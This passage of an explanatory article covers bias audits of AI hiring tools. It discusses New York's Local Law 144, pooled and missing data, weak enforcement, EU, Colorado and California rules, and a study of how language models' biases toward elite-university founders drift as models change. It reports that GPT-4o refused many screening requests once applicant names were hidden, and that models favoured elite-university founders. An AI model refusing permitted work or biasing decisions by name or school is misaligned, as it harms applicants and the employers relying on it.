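The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Fines can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

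Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the employer could still be breaking anti-discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks qualified people, whether a different name or wording changes the decision, or how the tool treats older or disabled applicants.

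### How the permitted data can hide a gap

Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, but they can combine records from several employers. An employer may rely on a combined audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. According to the city's FAQ, the employers don't need to have hired for the same type of position.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise this pooling in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They collected 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same results. Employers also set different cut-offs for the same tool, so a pooled selection rate may not match any single employer's rate. In the pymetrics records,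 the pooled figures passed the four-fifths rule even though dozens of individual positions failed it.

Pooling within one organisation can have the same effect. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the partly automated recruitment system of Barcelona's public employment agency. Overall rates looked equal, but groups differed substantially at particular stages of the process and in particular sectors.

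Some pooling of data is hard to avoid, because a first-time user has no records and a small employer may have too few. But an auditor who pools data could publish the results for each job and employer as well as the combined results.

An even more common problem, found in 83% of the audits, is that some applicants' race or sex was unknown. The city's example of CV screening shows how much uncertainty this can cause. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a published impact ratio of 0.84, but another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all.

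Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors fill the gaps by guessing people's groups, which avoids adding errors but leaves the uncertainty in place.

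If there are too few historical records, an auditor may use test data, but the city sets no standard for the quality of that data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores had no connection to the tool. Invented candidates like those in the Mind Interview test would at least have gone through the tool.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the rule for scores, which counts people above the median, can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the company interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and 4 women, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

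### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers around the end of 2023. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices to applicants for 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs didn't carry enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have emailed their notices or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, so these counts can't be used to calculate a rate of non-compliance.

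Employers may also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines for one tool could total at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with poor results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. This may partly explain why published results tend to look good. In the first 13 distinct reports, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8.

In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't necessarily mean its results were worse. Each of the early reports had about 30 ratios, so a typical report would contain a low one even if only 4% of ratios were low. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, as in any search through many small groups.

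Yearly renewal also seems inconsistent. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports typically omitted the tool's version number, so a reader couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios came from the applicants or the software.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem when they checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never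 reached the responsible department.

The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits. The city declined to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its existing process would have made such evidence hard to find.

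### Europe, Colorado and California

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine their data for possible bias, make the system suitably accurate and robust, assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it, and monitor it for as long as it is in use. Employers must monitor how the tool works, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. The Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or any other single measure, so developers have to justify their own choice of tests.

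These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay them, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). *Applied and Filtered*, from August, cites the Act as amended, which suggests that the changes had passed by then. The European Commission originally proposed delaying the start for hiring tools to December 2027 at the latest.

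Colorado passed a similarly broad law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and Goodwin notes that it also drops the required impact assessments. The remaining requirements mostly concern transparency. Companies must keep documentation and tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct wrong personal information and sometimes get a human to reconsider. They can't sue, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

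The Colorado law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it in court. LawFuel reported that xAI will file a request once the state has finished its detailed rules, and that a court order suspends enforcement until 14 days after the ruling on that request. Employers could therefore have duties in January that the state can't yet enforce.

California doesn't require a bias audit either, but it gives employers a strong reason to test. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools. They make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case, along with how thorough and recent the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. Employers must keep the related records for four years. Separate privacy regulations will apply from January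 2027 to larger businesses that let software replace human judgment in decisions such as hiring. These businesses will have to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

### A year in the life of an audit

New York treats an audit as current for a year. Facchini tested whether an audit of a commercial language model stays accurate that long. The models played a venture investor, reading a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then deciding whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's university, name and corresponding pronouns changed. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

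By the second round, only one of the four models from the first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Google had shut down one and Mistral had retired another. Together AI, a hosting company, had withdrawn the remaining one, a DeepSeek model, from the service that Facchini had used.

In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested about €17,000 more in founders from elite universities than in others. A year later, the difference was about €13,000, although the prompts were exactly the same. The main evidence for a change is that the nine effects of gender, origin and university Facchini measured, taken together, differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). However, no single effect changed significantly in the strictest analysis, which treats the 36 names as clusters and corrects for the number of effects.

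The replacement models also preferred elite universities, but DeepSeek's showed it in a different way:

| Advantage of founders from elite universities | DeepSeek, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of founders funded | 7 points higher | 33 points higher |
| Average amount among those funded | €30,435 more | €9,403 more |
| Average amount among all founders | €31,421 more | €75,055 more |

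The average gap across all founders had more than doubled, but an auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the preference had shrunk by more than two-thirds. A law that fixes one measure in advance can lead auditors to the same kind of mistake.

### Why the audited model changes

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can go out of date. One is version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering the infrastructure, default settings or safety filters. OpenAI's documentation says its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and can affect a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

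Product drift occurs when the provider replaces or removes the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so a company that missed the announcement could have kept citing an audit of a model it no longer used.

Providers promise little warning of model changes. Facchini read the policies and contracts of six companies and found that stated notice periods for established models ran up to six months, while Google stated none. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for a model in the study, though OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. Facchini also reads the EU AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model inside another company's high-risk system, even though the company selling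 that system has to monitor it.

The study has important limits. Its single author classified the policy documents alone, with help from a language model. The investment task was simulated, with no system prompt, and nobody checked whether the names conveyed the intended gender and origin. The 2025 records don't show which model actually answered, so Facchini can't say whether GPT-4.1 changed through version drift or a silent replacement. Three of the four replacement models ran a year after their predecessors, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from anything else that changed in that time.

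Even so, the retirements are documented and don't depend on the statistics. Because of the retirements alone, three of the four audits described something a company could no longer use in the same way.

### Keeping track of versions

Facchini proposes that every response should state which model produced it, and that audits should be repeated when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Providers would have to announce those changes. A company can already do part of this by choosing a dated version of a model if the provider offers one, logging the model name returned with each response, and testing again when it sees a retirement notice or redirect. It should also save the exact test prompts and scoring rules so it can tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

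Version records can miss changes in a model's behavior. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations within five weeks, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the increase could be ordinary variation between runs, and a log of model names could not have shown whether the model had changed. A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of this uncertainty, because it decides when the model changes.

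### What to test after a change

The builder also changes the application, usually more often than the provider changes the model. Repeating every test after every edit would be expensive, so it makes sense to match the tests to the change:

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model | Everything, including paired inputs, cases with known answers, graded answers and the input sweep |
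| The system prompt, company description or selection rule | Paired inputs and error rates by group, for every job affected |
| The documents or the search step | Questions that depend on the changed documents, a sample of other questions, and whether a name or other cue changes which documents come back |
| An input or output filter | Refusals and blocked inputs by group, then paired inputs |
| The code that reads the model's answer | Stored answers for which the correct decision is known |
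| The grader or its instructions | Old outputs that people have graded, checked separately for each group |
| The users | New cases for the new language, country, job or format, and a fresh random sample from the logs |

The table includes the company description because Karvonen and Marks saw racial gaps grow when they added one. It includes the filters because Hoffstedde and colleagues saw GPT-4o refuse many requests when they hid applicants' names.

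It's best to run the old and new versions on the same cases, because a paired comparison needs fewer of them. If the old model is being retired, the company has to do this before the shutdown date. It should start when the retirement notice arrives, since it may have only three months.

The company can run a small fixed set of cases every week to detect unannounced changes. Suppose it uses 200 CVs and knows that 5% of decisions differ between two runs of the unchanged assistant. About 10 decisions should then differ from the reference run each week. Eighteen or more would differ by chance only about 1% of the time, so a count that high would justify a full test. Counting differences can miss small shifts in the assistant's probabilities, so the company should also compare the number of acceptances. The weekly check can show that the assistant may have changed since the company tested it,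 but it doesn't measure bias.

A company in New York that replaces a model has no historical data on the new one. It can run the new model on last year's applications from people who stated their race and sex, then calculate the impact ratios for each job before using the model on new applicants. The city would probably class the results as test data because they don't come from real use of the tool, so the published summary would have to explain where they came from. Once the company has enough records from real use, it can use those instead.
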